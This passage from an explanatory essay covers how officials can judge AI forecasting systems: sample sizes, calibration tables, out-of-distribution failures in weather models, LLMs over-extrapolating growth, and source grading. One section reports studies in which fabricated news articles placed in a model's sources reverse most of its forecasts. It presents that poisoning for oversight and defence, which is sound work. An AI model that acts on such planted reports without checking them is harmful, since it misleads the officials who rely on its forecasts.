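Dominus tested whether the mix of questions in 2024 favoured one side, and found that correcting for it changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. No correction can show how superforecasters would do today, with two more years of practice and current AI tools. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Until it publishes them, "as good as superforecasters"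 on this benchmark means as good as the forecasts 39 people made on one day in 2024.

The benchmark also shows every forecaster a recent market price. In August, someone who copied that price would have scored 70.9 on the index for these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The two strongest entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did significantly better than the price when tested individually, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled them out.

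This matters to the gas official because no market sets a price on the pipeline. Without the market price, the typical score of the institute's own simple models fell from 68.1 to 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Cassi's system has research tools that those models lack, so its score would probably fall less. The official should still ask the vendor for its results on questions that had no market price or public forecast.

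### How many questions are enough

The Metaculus bot team's spring score of −1.25 came from 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points each way, or about 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.82. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives the standard deviation of scores on individual questions, about 18.2 points. The gap Metaculus was trying to measure was therefore tiny compared with that variation.

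Suppose the professionals really are one point better. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the teams are equal, the number of questions must be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2² / 1² ≈ 2,600.

At roughly a hundred questions a season and three seasons a year, this would take nearly nine years, and every system tested would be obsolete by then. One season is enough to reliably detect a gap of about five points. That sufficed to show that the bots were behind in 2025, when they trailed by 20 points, but it can't show who is ahead now. The summer result is no more precise, although the gap was smaller. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26, which implies an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6.

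The professionals could win 64% of the spring questions and still nearly tie if they won by less than they lost by. Suppose one team forecasts 5% and another forecasts 15% for events that happen 10% of the time. The 90% of the time that the event doesn't happen, the first team wins by 0.02 Brier points (0.15² − 0.05²). When it does happen, the first team loses by 0.18. The first team wins nine questions out of ten, but the two teams' average scores are equal. In the spring contest, if the professionals' wins averaged ten points, the bots' wins must have averaged about fourteen.

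An official may find it more useful to know whether events happen as often as the forecaster says, but checking this also takes many forecasts when the events are rare. If a forecaster gives each of 800 events a 1% chance, about eight will happen if the forecaster is right, and about sixteen if the true rate is 2%. An official who flags the forecaster when thirteen or more happen would catch the 2% error about 81% of the time and wrongly flag an accurate forecaster about 6% of the time. With only 100 forecasts, the chance that none of the events happens is 37% if the true rate is 1% and 13% if it is 2%, so seeing no events is weak evidence that the forecaster is right. The gas official would need even more forecasts, about 1,100, to find out whether events forecast at 7% really happen 9% of the time, a rate that would justify buying the reserve.

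These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the company's forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the forecasters rated the Democrat's chances about ten points higher than the market did, and all three Democrats won. That may reflect skill, but a general lean towards Democrats would have had the same effect in a year when Democrats did well. A single result can also shift the average. Alaska was still undecided, and a Republican win there would have raised the superforecasters' score to 0.108.

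A forecaster can also gain by gambling when the questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 had to forecast American politics in 2025. If it assumed one candidate would win the presidency, it would do very well half the time and very badly the other half, so it would be more likely to top a leaderboard than an honest forecaster that allowed for either result. An official choosing a system should expect the top-ranked one to do somewhat worse afterwards, and should look for one that did well over several separate periods.

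### Reading a calibration table

A calibration table groups forecasts by their probability and compares the number of events expected from those probabilities with the number that happened. In the vendor's table below, the last column gives the range that would contain the actual number about 95% of the time if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Range consistent with luck |
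|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 400 | 12 | 12 | 6–19 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 14 | 5–16 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 27 | 11–25 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 26 | 22–33 |

Luck could easily explain the 10% row, where 40% more events happened than expected. The 30% row is harder to attribute to luck, because 45% of those events happened. Even so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least one row out of range about 15% of the time. The error also makes no difference to the gas official, who would buy the reserve at either 30% or 45%. The official needs accurate forecasts near the thresholds of 4% for the storage site and 8% for the reserve, and the 3% row looks perfect.

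The official can use a calibrated row to work out how many events to expect. Höltgen calls forecasts calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen. If the official faces 400 decisions, each with a forecast of 3%, and the forecasts are calibrated on that set, twelve of the events will happen and the official can budget for them. The official can't tell from calibration which twelve will happen, and the forecasts may not be calibrated on a smaller group within the 400.

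Suppose 40 of the vendor's 3% forecasts were about armed conflict, and five of those events happened, compared with seven of the other 360. The forecasts were far too low for conflict (12.5% happened) and somewhat too high for everything else (1.9% happened), and the errors cancelled out. An official who used the forecasts for 40 decisions about storage sites in conflict zones would open none of the sites, because each forecast would be 3%, below the 4% threshold. The five stoppages would cost €250 million, at €50 million each, whereas opening every site would have cost €80 million.

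EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. These forecasts came from crowds and markets, but AI systems that rely on market prices could inherit the bias.

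The official should therefore ask for the table for conflict or energy questions alone, and should choose the category before seeing any results. A calibrated forecaster would have five or more events among 40 forecasts of 3% only 0.7% of the time. But if the official checked ten categories of that size, the chance that at least one would look that bad is about 6%. Restricting the table to the relevant questions also leaves fewer forecasts, which makes the estimate of the forecaster's calibration less precise.

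A calibration table can make the better forecaster look worse. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave with a hundred cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite being far more useful. The official should read the table alongside a Brier score on the same questions.

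### Whether people can read these records

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well officials or the general public read forecasting records, or on whether training helps. Even specialists make mistakes, such as relying on the before-and-after check for leakage and on search filters that don't work. Readers who compare ForecastBench scores without reading the method could also wrongly conclude that human forecasters are getting worse. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The score fell because the index depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder.

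The skill clearly matters, but nobody has shown that a typical overseer has it or can learn it. Others can do much of the work. A statistician, or an AI system unconnected with the vendor, can compute the intervals and calibration tables from a complete list of dated forecasts and outcomes. The overseer has to insist on getting that list and identify which past questions resemble the decision at hand.

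## Recognising cases the record does not cover

A calibration table for conflict questions helps the gas official only if this winter's question resembles those in the table. Statisticians call a question out of distribution if it is unlike the ones used to train or score the forecaster.

A question can fall outside the record in several ways. The kind of event may be new, for instance if the record covers shelling and sabotage but this winter's threat is a cyberattack on the compressors. The official may need a forecast for ten years ahead when every scored question resolved within a few months. The rules may have changed, perhaps because a new transit treaty lets the operator cut the flow when a bill goes unpaid. Or the forecast may rest on a trend that has to end, such as a monthly doubling of attacks on the pipeline.

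The record can cover rare events. Even if a stoppage happens only once in fifty winters, a forecaster has some relevant evidence if shelling causes it in the same way that it caused earlier stoppages.

### Rare events and new kinds of event

Weather forecasting provides the cleanest experiments on this difference, because researchers can delete a type of event from the training data and see how the model forecasts it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data minus every moment when the tropics contained a storm of roughly Category 3 or above. Both versions then forecast twenty Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

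Lower pressure at a storm's centre means a stronger storm, and Category 5 here meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The fully trained version forecast the storms' growth fairly well. The other version's training data contained no tropical pressures below 988 hPa, and its forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already below 988, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

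The output showed no sign of the error. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran the restricted version 255 times, varying the starting conditions and the training run, and every forecast showed the hurricane weakening at first. The usual scores did not reveal the error either, because the two versions forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well.

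Two more versions show that the model needed examples of strong tropical storms, but not necessarily from the same ocean. When Sun and colleagues deleted strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify. Its forecasts often reached Category 5, though it did worse than the fully trained version. The training data still included the same process in other oceans. Every version's training data also included plenty of pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical ones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

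So the official should look for past cases with the same cause, even if they happened elsewhere. Shelling that stopped another country's pipeline is a much more useful precedent than a stoppage of the same length over an unpaid bill.

Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models were more accurate than the main European physics-based model on ordinary weather but less accurate on records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so an official would have learned little from finding that three of them agreed.

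Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argued that this comparison was unfair. Developers had trained those AI models to minimise squared error, which makes a model output the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is always milder than the most extreme of them. Wessel and colleagues compared newer AI systems, which produce dozens of possible forecasts, with a physics-based system that does the same. For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores were 21–24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, but only 9–21% were hotter than every AI forecast.

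Their study covers only temperature in a single year, and the result depends partly on what counts as a record. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 local heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI systems clearly did better on one reconstruction, had mixed results on the other, and were ahead again when tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

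This is consistent with the experiment with the deleted storms. Heat that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another, so the AI systems had probably seen something like it. Wessel and colleagues also say their results don't rule out trouble with events beyond the training data.

A forecaster can also be reliable about one aspect of an event and not another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that the best AI system forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, but underestimated the cyclones' peak winds. Similarly, a forecaster that is good at predicting whether the gas will stop may be bad at predicting for how long.

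### Fast growth that has to end

More capable language models can be worse at forecasting a quantity that is growing fast and may reverse, which is worrying for people who rely on them. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to thirty models, depending on the test, to forecast quantities rather than answer yes or no. Each model gave five percentiles for each quantity. Its 90th percentile, for example, is the number it gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability, measured by an index of many benchmarks, and their forecasting accuracy. The correlation would be +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse.

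The first tests used simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players run rival civilisations. The models read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury. More capable models did better at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest. At the longest horizon, the correlation between capability and accuracy was negative for the four quantities that often collapse (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that are protected from lasting declines (number of technologies and overall score).

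To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated fifty artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially, then crashed after a public-health measure slowed the spread. The models saw the first sixty days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control series grew linearly before a similar crash. Stronger models tended to do worse on the epidemics and better on the control. An appendix reports the control result as null, but either way, a crash alone doesn't put stronger models at a disadvantage.

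| Series | How far ahead | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | Shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Simulated worlds | Longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
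| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Twelve hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| Influenza in the US, recent seasons | Pooled | +0.14 |
| Influenza in the US, 1919–1951 | Pooled | +0.22 |

The more capable models detected exponential growth and raised their 90th percentile forecasts to follow it, but their 10th percentile forecasts hardly moved. When the exponential growth ended, their 90th percentile forecasts were far above the outcome.

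A test within the Llama 3.1 family of models suggests that both size and post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) contribute to the error. On new artificial epidemics, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

Neither influenza result is distinguishable from zero. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had named fast growth with a risk of reversal as the trigger. They suggest that influenza doesn't grow explosively enough. This explanation is plausible, but the historical test used only seven models and could easily have missed a real effect.

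The stronger models may have done worse partly because they didn't know what the numbers were. Naming the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, so the stronger models were ahead again. Identifying the house prices also made the correlation positive. Similar labels weakened the effect for measles and the artificial epidemics but made no difference for hyperinflation. A label can also help a model remember what happened, so some of the improvement on COVID-19 may come from memory rather than judgement.

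The models forecast hyperinflation badly even though they could identify the crises. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each country at the time, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize", but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A general reminder that the trend might not continue did not improve forecasts for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it helped somewhat with house prices.

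These results are less alarming for the gas official than they first appear. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, so these series can't show how often such breaks happen. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season, but the result depends heavily on three models from one company, Mistral. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks is −0.20, which could be due to chance. Merrill and colleagues also tested models on their own, rather than forecasting systems with research tools, and developers have since released stronger models.

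Even so, the official shouldn't rely on a language model alone to extrapolate a fast-growing quantity. Xu and colleagues note that current evidence doesn't show that language models extend series of numbers better than specialised forecasting models do. An epidemiologist's model, for example, is built to show the epidemic ending as the disease runs out of people to infect.

### How a yes-or-no score can hide the error

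The track records in the previous section are mostly Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, which can miss the problem completely. Suppose there were 40 attacks on the pipeline last month and the number has been doubling every month. The official wants to know how many there will be in the sixth month from now, to decide how many repair crews to hire. If the doubling continued, there would be 2,560, but a ceasefire holds and there are 20.

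| | Cautious forecaster | Trend-following forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% chance of 20 attacks, 50% chance of 100 | 60% chance of 20 attacks, 40% chance of 2,560 |
| Probability of more than 60 attacks | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score on that question | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Score over the whole distribution | 20 | 406 |

The trend-following forecaster does better on the question "Will there be more than 60 attacks?" But it also gives a 40% chance of more than 500 attacks and the same chance of more than 2,000, while the cautious forecaster gives both outcomes no chance. A score based only on the threshold of 60 does not reflect this difference.

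The last row adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The cautious forecaster is wrong by 50 percentage points at 80 thresholds, from "more than 20" to "more than 99", which gives 80 × 0.25 = 20. The trend-following forecaster is wrong by 40 points at 2,540 thresholds, which gives 2,540 × 0.16 ≈ 406. Statisticians call this the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In general it is

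CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the bracket counts as 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. When they turned the models' percentiles for the collapse-prone quantities in the simulated worlds into yes-or-no forecasts, capability had a correlation of +0.50 with performance, compared with −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS. On measles at 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from one that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% did. Their worse CRPS therefore came mainly from predicted case counts higher than almost any state ever had.

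Whether the more capable models are worse therefore depends on the decision. Their 90th percentiles were closer to calibrated. A calibrated 90th percentile would be above the outcome 90% of the time. For measles at 16 weeks, it was above the outcome only 21% of the time across all the models, though more often for the more capable ones. Their forecasts better reflected the chance of a large number but did worse at limiting how large it could be. An official who needs only a yes-or-no answer, as with the gas reserve, should probably still prefer the stronger model. But an official who hires crews in proportion to the expected number of attacks would plan for 60 attacks with the cautious forecaster and 1,036 with the trend-following one.

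The example also shows why the choice of cases matters. A study that includes only trends that broke will always make the cautious forecaster look better. If the doubling had continued, however, the cautious forecaster would have scored 2,480 and the trend-following one 914. The latter has the better average score if such growth continues more than about 20% of the time.

### Telling a gap in the record from an excuse

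Alexander set aside the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI because he thought the question lay outside what AI forecasters are good at. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives some support for this. AI forecasters have mostly been tested on questions such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. In the past, AI experts predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did.

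The treaty is unusual because it would rely on cryptographic checks of what data centres are doing. But much of the question is about diplomacy between rival powers, which has a long history, and expertise in how AI will develop may not extend to diplomacy.

In the same essay, Alexander accepted a forecast of 7% for another question, whether the rate of colds would be halved by 2040. That forecast looked 14 years ahead and depended on technology that doesn't exist yet, so it was at least as far outside the record. Alexander raised the objection only when the number was unwelcome. That doesn't make the objection wrong, but an overseer who raises it should be willing to raise it against welcome forecasts too.

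The objection also achieves less than people may hope. It says that the forecast is unreliable, which is different from saying that it is too low. Suppose Alexander thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecaster's methods are useless for this question, and would put the treaty at 20% in that case. The combined probability is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

That is nearly three times the original forecast, but the treaty is still very unlikely. Even if the methods had a 50% chance of being useless, the answer would be only 10.5%. The 20% also needs justification, such as the success rate of comparable negotiations.

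The same small doubt changes the gas official's decision. It raises the forecast from 7% to 8.3%, just above the 8% threshold for buying the reserve. Doubts about coverage tend to push very low forecasts upwards, because a forecast of 7% can be too high by at most 7 points but too low by as many as 93. An official who wants to buy the reserve could therefore justify it almost every year by finding something new about the winter.

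Alexander could also have accepted the 1% and kept supporting the campaign. That decision depends on how much the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty. If the treaty is worth a thousand times what the campaign costs, an increase of 0.1 percentage points is enough to break even.

### A checklist and how well it works

The official could answer four questions before seeing the forecast:

1. Has the same cause produced an event like this before, here or elsewhere?
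2. Has anyone scored the forecaster this far ahead?
3. Have the rules changed, or the way people measure the outcome?
4. Is something growing at an accelerating rate, and what would stop it?

Writing down the answers first prevents the official from discovering a gap in the record only when the number is disappointing.

In the storm experiments, an overseer who asked the first question would correctly flag Category 5 storms for the model that had seen no strong tropical storms, but not for the models that had seen them in another ocean. The overseer would probably also not flag most local heat records. Someone who asked the cruder question "Has this ever happened here?" would flag every local heat record, including the many that the newer AI systems forecast well.

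The fourth question correctly flags measles and not straight-line growth, but it also flags influenza, where the stronger models showed no clear disadvantage. This may be a false alarm, though a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the influenza forecasts were good. The second question flags the forecast about colds, and nobody will know until 2040 whether that is correct.

This is a weak test because the checklist was written with these cases in mind. A fair test would apply the checklist to new questions and later compare the forecaster's scores on flagged and unflagged questions. Unusual questions may be harder for any forecaster, so the comparison should also score a simple method, such as forecasting from the base rate alone.

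False alarms are likely to be common even if the checklist works well. Suppose 5% of an official's questions are out of distribution, and the official flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of a hundred questions, the official would flag four correctly and nineteen wrongly, so about one flag in six would be right. This error rate is acceptable if a flag leads to an hour of extra research, but not if it leads the official to ignore the forecast.

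Nobody seems to have measured how often people and AI systems correctly recognise new kinds of questions, or how often they mistake familiar ones for new. An experiment could mix familiar and new questions, ask people and AI systems to pick out the new ones, and count each group's correct answers and false alarms. Without that experiment, the claim that people are better than machines at spotting novelty is a guess, so the skill doesn't yet meet the conditions for being worth keeping.

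An overseer may be able to recognise these cases without a special sense of novelty. Anyone who knew that FourCastNet's training data contained no strong tropical storms could have predicted its failure without knowing much about the weather. The overseer needs a description of the data used to train and score the forecaster, which the vendor can supply.

### Leaving it to a machine

A simple way to answer the first question automatically is to count comparable past cases. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built a system that does something like this. One of its methods searches a data series for similar stretches and uses them only if it finds at least twenty. The system chooses between this method and others based on how much relevant history exists, how far ahead it must forecast, whether a market price is available, and how much the evidence conflicts.

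Across 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025, the version that kept adjusting its rules had an average Brier score of 0.1839, barely better than the 0.1841 for always using the historical method. On one of those sets, the best rule that did not use hindsight scored 0.1846, while choosing the best method for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.1196. That gap overstates how much a better rule could improve the score. If two forecasters always give 40% and 60% for the toss of a fair coin, each scores 0.26 on average, and picking whichever turned out closer scores 0.16, although no rule could have made that choice in advance. Wang tested simple programs, so a leading AI forecaster might do better at choosing, or have less to gain.

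Another common idea is to run a forecaster many times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning. This can catch some problems, but it would have failed for Hurricane Lee, where all 255 runs made the same mistake. Runs that rely on the same training data can all be wrong about cases the data doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

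A system could also abstain, declining to give a probability when it finds too few comparable cases. Its developer has to set the minimum number, and a higher minimum avoids more bad forecasts but also withholds more good ones. When the system abstains, the official still has to decide whether to buy the reserve, because doing nothing means not buying it. It would be more useful than abstaining for the system to give its probability along with the number of comparable cases, the closest ones, and how this case differs from them.

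An AI system can already complete most of the checklist, since the first three questions largely involve looking things up. It can't look up a change that isn't public, such as a clause in an unpublished transit treaty, so the official has to supply that information.

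## Judging the sources behind a forecast

An AI forecaster that reasons well and has a good record on familiar questions can still give the gas official a bad number if it has read a false report. Searching the news before answering exposes it to such reports, but it can also help because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a policy announcement or a report of an outbreak may change the outlook before any figures reflect the change.

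### What a false report does to a forecast

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how much one fabricated news article changes a forecast. They gave recent language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, a few news passages and asked them 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sport, politics and the economy. Then they added a fabricated article to the passages and asked the questions again. The article reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had first pointed the other way, and 74% of such forecasts on the prediction-market questions. For political questions, the figure was 88%.

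Some forecasts change when the question is simply asked again. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the share-price questions without the fabricated article, 17% of the forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from it reversed. Any new article might also have an effect, so they tested a genuine one. It changed the decision a reader would take from the forecast in 22% of share-price cases and 17% of the others. The fabricated article did so about three times as often, in 64% and 52% of cases.

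On a yes-or-no question, a reversal means the probability crossed 50%. A much smaller shift would mislead the gas official, whose threshold is 8%. However, the article had less effect on forecasts that looked further ahead. On a separate set of share-price questions, it reversed 72% of forecasts for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty. Zhang and Stadie did not test forecasts for a whole winter.

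The harm hardly showed in the average accuracy of the share-price forecasts:

| | Correct direction without the article | Correct direction with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The articles pointed the right way about half the time, so the gains cancelled out the losses. An official who saw only the last row would have no reason to worry. The overall score changed little partly because short-term share prices are so hard to predict that the models had little accuracy to lose. If a forecaster is better than chance and the false reports always contradict its predictions, its score gets worse. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Corroboration Illusion*, using five fabricated articles for each of 500 ForecastBench questions, and their best forecaster's Brier score worsened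 from 0.18 to 0.37.

Lu and Zhang also varied the name of the publisher. Fabricated articles raised the forecast probability by 21.5 percentage points when attributed to major news agencies and by 21.2 points when attributed to obscure websites, so the models evidently gave no weight to the publisher. However, these were small open models with 7–8 billion parameters, and even without false articles they scored worse than always answering with the base rate. Leading models may pay more attention to the publisher.

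A fabricated article can still mislead a forecasting system that searches more thoroughly. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two of the strongest forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search an archive of a few thousand passages. On political questions, the two systems found the fabricated article in 97–98% of runs, and it reversed 63% of one system's opposing forecasts and 74% of the other's. A simple system that searched once found it in 33% of runs, and 31% of its forecasts reversed. The stronger systems read much more, which dilutes the effect of any one article but makes them more likely to find it. A single article may be harder to find on the open web than in this small archive.

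The system's written explanation is more useful here than its score. The fabricated event was the stated reason for the answer in 95% of the simple system's forecasts and in roughly 80% of the separate forecasts that the larger systems combine. Very few explanations included any doubt that the event had happened, but an official who read one would usually know which claim to check.

### Tracing a claim and counting its origins

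Suppose the explanation for the 7% forecast includes the claim that a militia has moved artillery within range of the pipeline, with citations to three news sites. The official should start by following each article's links and attributions back to someone who saw the guns, a satellite photograph, or a dead end. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services should treat what people tell them, calls this tracing the claim's genealogy.

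The official then has to judge separately how plausible the claim was before anyone reported it and how much a report from this source adds. Suppose the official would have put the chance of artillery near the pipeline at 10%. The claim comes from a local reporter, who would report artillery 40% of the time if it were there and 10% if it weren't. The report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Using Bayes' rule, the official multiplies the original odds by this ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

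If three reporters reached the same conclusion independently, the official multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 9, or 88%. If two of the sites copied the third, there is only one independent report, and the probability is still 31%. To see how this affects the forecast, suppose the chance of a stoppage is 14% if the artillery is there and 4% if it isn't.

| Evidence | Odds that the artillery is there | Probability | Chance of a stoppage |
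|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 9 | 10% | 5% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% | 7% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% | 13% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 to 9 | 31% | 7% |

A forecaster that counted the copies as independent reports would give 13% instead of 7%, and the official would buy the reserve for no good reason.

The official often can't tell whether the sites copied each other, and even a small chance that they did greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three carry one reporter's story and a 90% chance that they worked separately. The probability of seeing three matching reports is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4³, or 9.8%, if the artillery is there, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 1.1%, if it isn't. The ratio is about 9 instead of 64, so the probability that the artillery is there is 50% instead of 88%. If the chance of copying is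 50%, that probability falls to 34%, hardly more than for a single report. Three reporters working separately would rarely all publish the same story, so the match is itself evidence of copying.

A reprint can still add evidence, for example if the editor phoned the region first and would have dropped the story had nobody confirmed it. The official needs to know what each site did to check the story.

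Sources who have never communicated can also agree because they want the same thing. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, most of the human reports of weapons programmes in Iraq before the 2003 war came from the Iraqi opposition, whose members had an interest in reporting such programmes whether or not they existed. Suppose three gas traders, each of whom would profit from higher prices, separately warn the official about artillery. If each would give the warning 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, each warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Together, the three warnings raise the probability from 10% to 14%.

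Each extra link between the witness and the reader loses information. The essay treats reliability as the share of information that survives a link and multiplies the reliabilities along the chain, so a claim that a 0.9 source repeats from a 0.5 source has a reliability of 0.45.

Detail is valuable when independent sources agree on it. If two strangers each name a seven-digit code and say they are guessing, the chance of a match by luck is one in ten million. A match would be strong evidence that something connects their answers, even though neither person is reliable. But when the detail comes from a single source, each added detail makes the account less likely to be entirely true. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories that no independent source confirmed. The German and American services believed it partly because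 it was so detailed.

### How intelligence services grade sources

Intelligence services have long tried to judge a source separately from its claims. British naval intelligence developed a code for this during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An analyst gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is rated B2.

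Analysts tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or C3, although they are instructed to judge the source's reliability and the information's credibility independently. B2 is reportedly the most common grade. *From Unreliable Sources* quotes Irwin and Mandel, who call it the "accountability sweet spot" because it makes the information sound valuable without making the analyst sound overconfident.

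People who receive the grades don't interpret them consistently either. In a 1975 study by Samet, US army captains used the codes to judge which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, and separately gave a probability for each code. In a third of cases, their answers to the two tasks conflicted or were ambiguous. In more recent experiments, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public rated information by its code alone, and the two groups responded in much the same way. When asked how trustworthy the *information* was, both gave more weight to the *source's* grade. Participants didn't see the reports themselves, so the experiments don't show how analysts would handle a real case.

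The code can also lead an official to count the same evidence twice. Under Bayes' rule, the letter should help the reader estimate the likelihood ratio, and the number should describe how plausible the claim was before the report. But a claim gets a 1 if other sources have confirmed it, so an official who starts from a high plausibility because of the 1, and then counts the other sources' reports as well, has used those reports twice. The code also has no rule for combining the two grades into a probability.

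The letter grade usually reflects how often the source was right in the past, so it shares a problem with forecasters' track records. An adversary can let a source pass on many true but trivial reports and then use it for one important lie. The official needs to know whether the source has been right about claims like this one.

### What fact-checkers do differently

The official may know nothing about a website that the forecaster cites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar sites. One task was to compare articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Another used a site about the minimum wage that a research institute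 appeared to run, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the splinter group's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time to find the institute behind the wage site | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |

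Most of the historians and students stayed on the site and studied it closely. Its logo, abstract and references impressed them, and 60% of the students thought the splinter group was the more reliable of the two. The fact-checkers left almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One spent eight seconds on the splinter group's page before searching for its name, and assessed the group correctly in under two minutes.

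The historians' results should worry an experienced official. Historians judge sources for a living, but they work mostly with printed ones in archives, and few transferred the skill to websites. The groups were small, though, and the tasks suited the fact-checkers, because a search would reveal something hidden about each site. Lateral reading also works less well on the artillery story. It can show who runs a news site, but a search for the claim itself may just return more copies of the story.

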